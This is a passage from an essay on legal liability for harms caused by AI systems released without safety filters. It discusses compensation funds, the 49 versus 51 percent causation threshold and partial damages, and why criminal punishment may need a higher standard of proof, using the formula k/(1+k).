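One option is to separate the question of whether victims are compensated from the question of who pays. *Why Is Corrective Justice Just?* (Sherwin, 1992) describes an early view of the philosopher Jules Coleman that wrongful losses must be put right, but not necessarily by the person who caused them. Careless developers could then pay into a fund for victims, and courts would not have to pretend that a company had injured a particular person. The fund's administrators would still be unable to identify the four,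 so they would have to divide the money among all ten or find more to compensate them fully.

### Forty-nine percent and fifty-one

Suppose two people each lose $1 million, and the chance that the missing filter caused the loss is 49 percent for the first and 51 percent for the second. The first receives nothing, while the second receives the full $1 million.

The first victim can argue that the company was careless and the victim was not, so doubt about the cause should count against the company. This is a strong reason for some payment, but it goes too far as a reason for full payment, because it would apply equally if there were only a 10 percent chance that safety practice would have prevented the harm. The company can answer that its carelessness may have made no difference to this person, and that someone just below any threshold will always feel unfairly treated.

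When the probability of causation is 51 percent, the company can complain that it pays full damages even though it did not cause the injury in 49 of every 100 such cases. The victim can reply that the company could have avoided the dispute by installing the filter, and that losing half of the award would hurt a person with medical bills more than overpaying by that amount would hurt a large company. Pressman's proposal for partial damages on both sides of 50 percent would give the two victims $490,000 and $510,000, which treats them alike but fully compensates neither.

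*Of Two Wrongs That Make a Right* defends winner-take-all awards, partly because they help regulate how many people go to court. Partial damages would let people sue over a 10 percent chance, and each such claim would need its own estimate. That is a practical reason for a threshold, but it would also support a minimum probability for partial damages, and it does not explain why moving from 49 to 51 percent should change the award by $1 million. The jump is easier to accept when evidence about the particular injury, such as a log or a witness's testimony, has persuaded the court than when the only evidence is a measured rate, because few tests could reliably distinguish 49 percent from 51.

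### Why punishment may need more certainty

The 50 percent threshold minimises the cost of mistakes only if both kinds are equally bad, an assumption that Ben-Shahar identifies in the economic case for it. If wrongly holding someone responsible is k times as bad as wrongly letting someone off, a court should do so only when the probability is above:

k / (1 + k)

When k is 1, the threshold is 50 percent. The eighteenth-century English judge William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we follow him and set k at 10, the threshold is about 91 percent, so a manager in case B would go free and one in case C might not. A threshold of 99 percent implies that a wrongful conviction is 99 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

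The formula does not determine k, but there are good reasons to set it higher for punishment than for damages. If a company wrongly pays damages, the money at least goes to an injured person, whereas wrongly imprisoning a manager compensates nobody. A court could in theory shorten a prison sentence to reflect its doubt, as it can reduce damages, but by convicting the manager of homicide it would still declare them responsible for a death, perhaps falsely, however short the sentence.

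The best argument for accepting less certainty is that damages deter least when a disaster would cost more than the company could pay. A manager who does not fear for the company's assets may still fear prison. But even with a low threshold, the threat of prison would deter managers only if the prosecution could trace the disaster to the missing safeguard. An offence of unsafe release would not require that link, because the prosecution would only have to prove that a required safeguard was missing.
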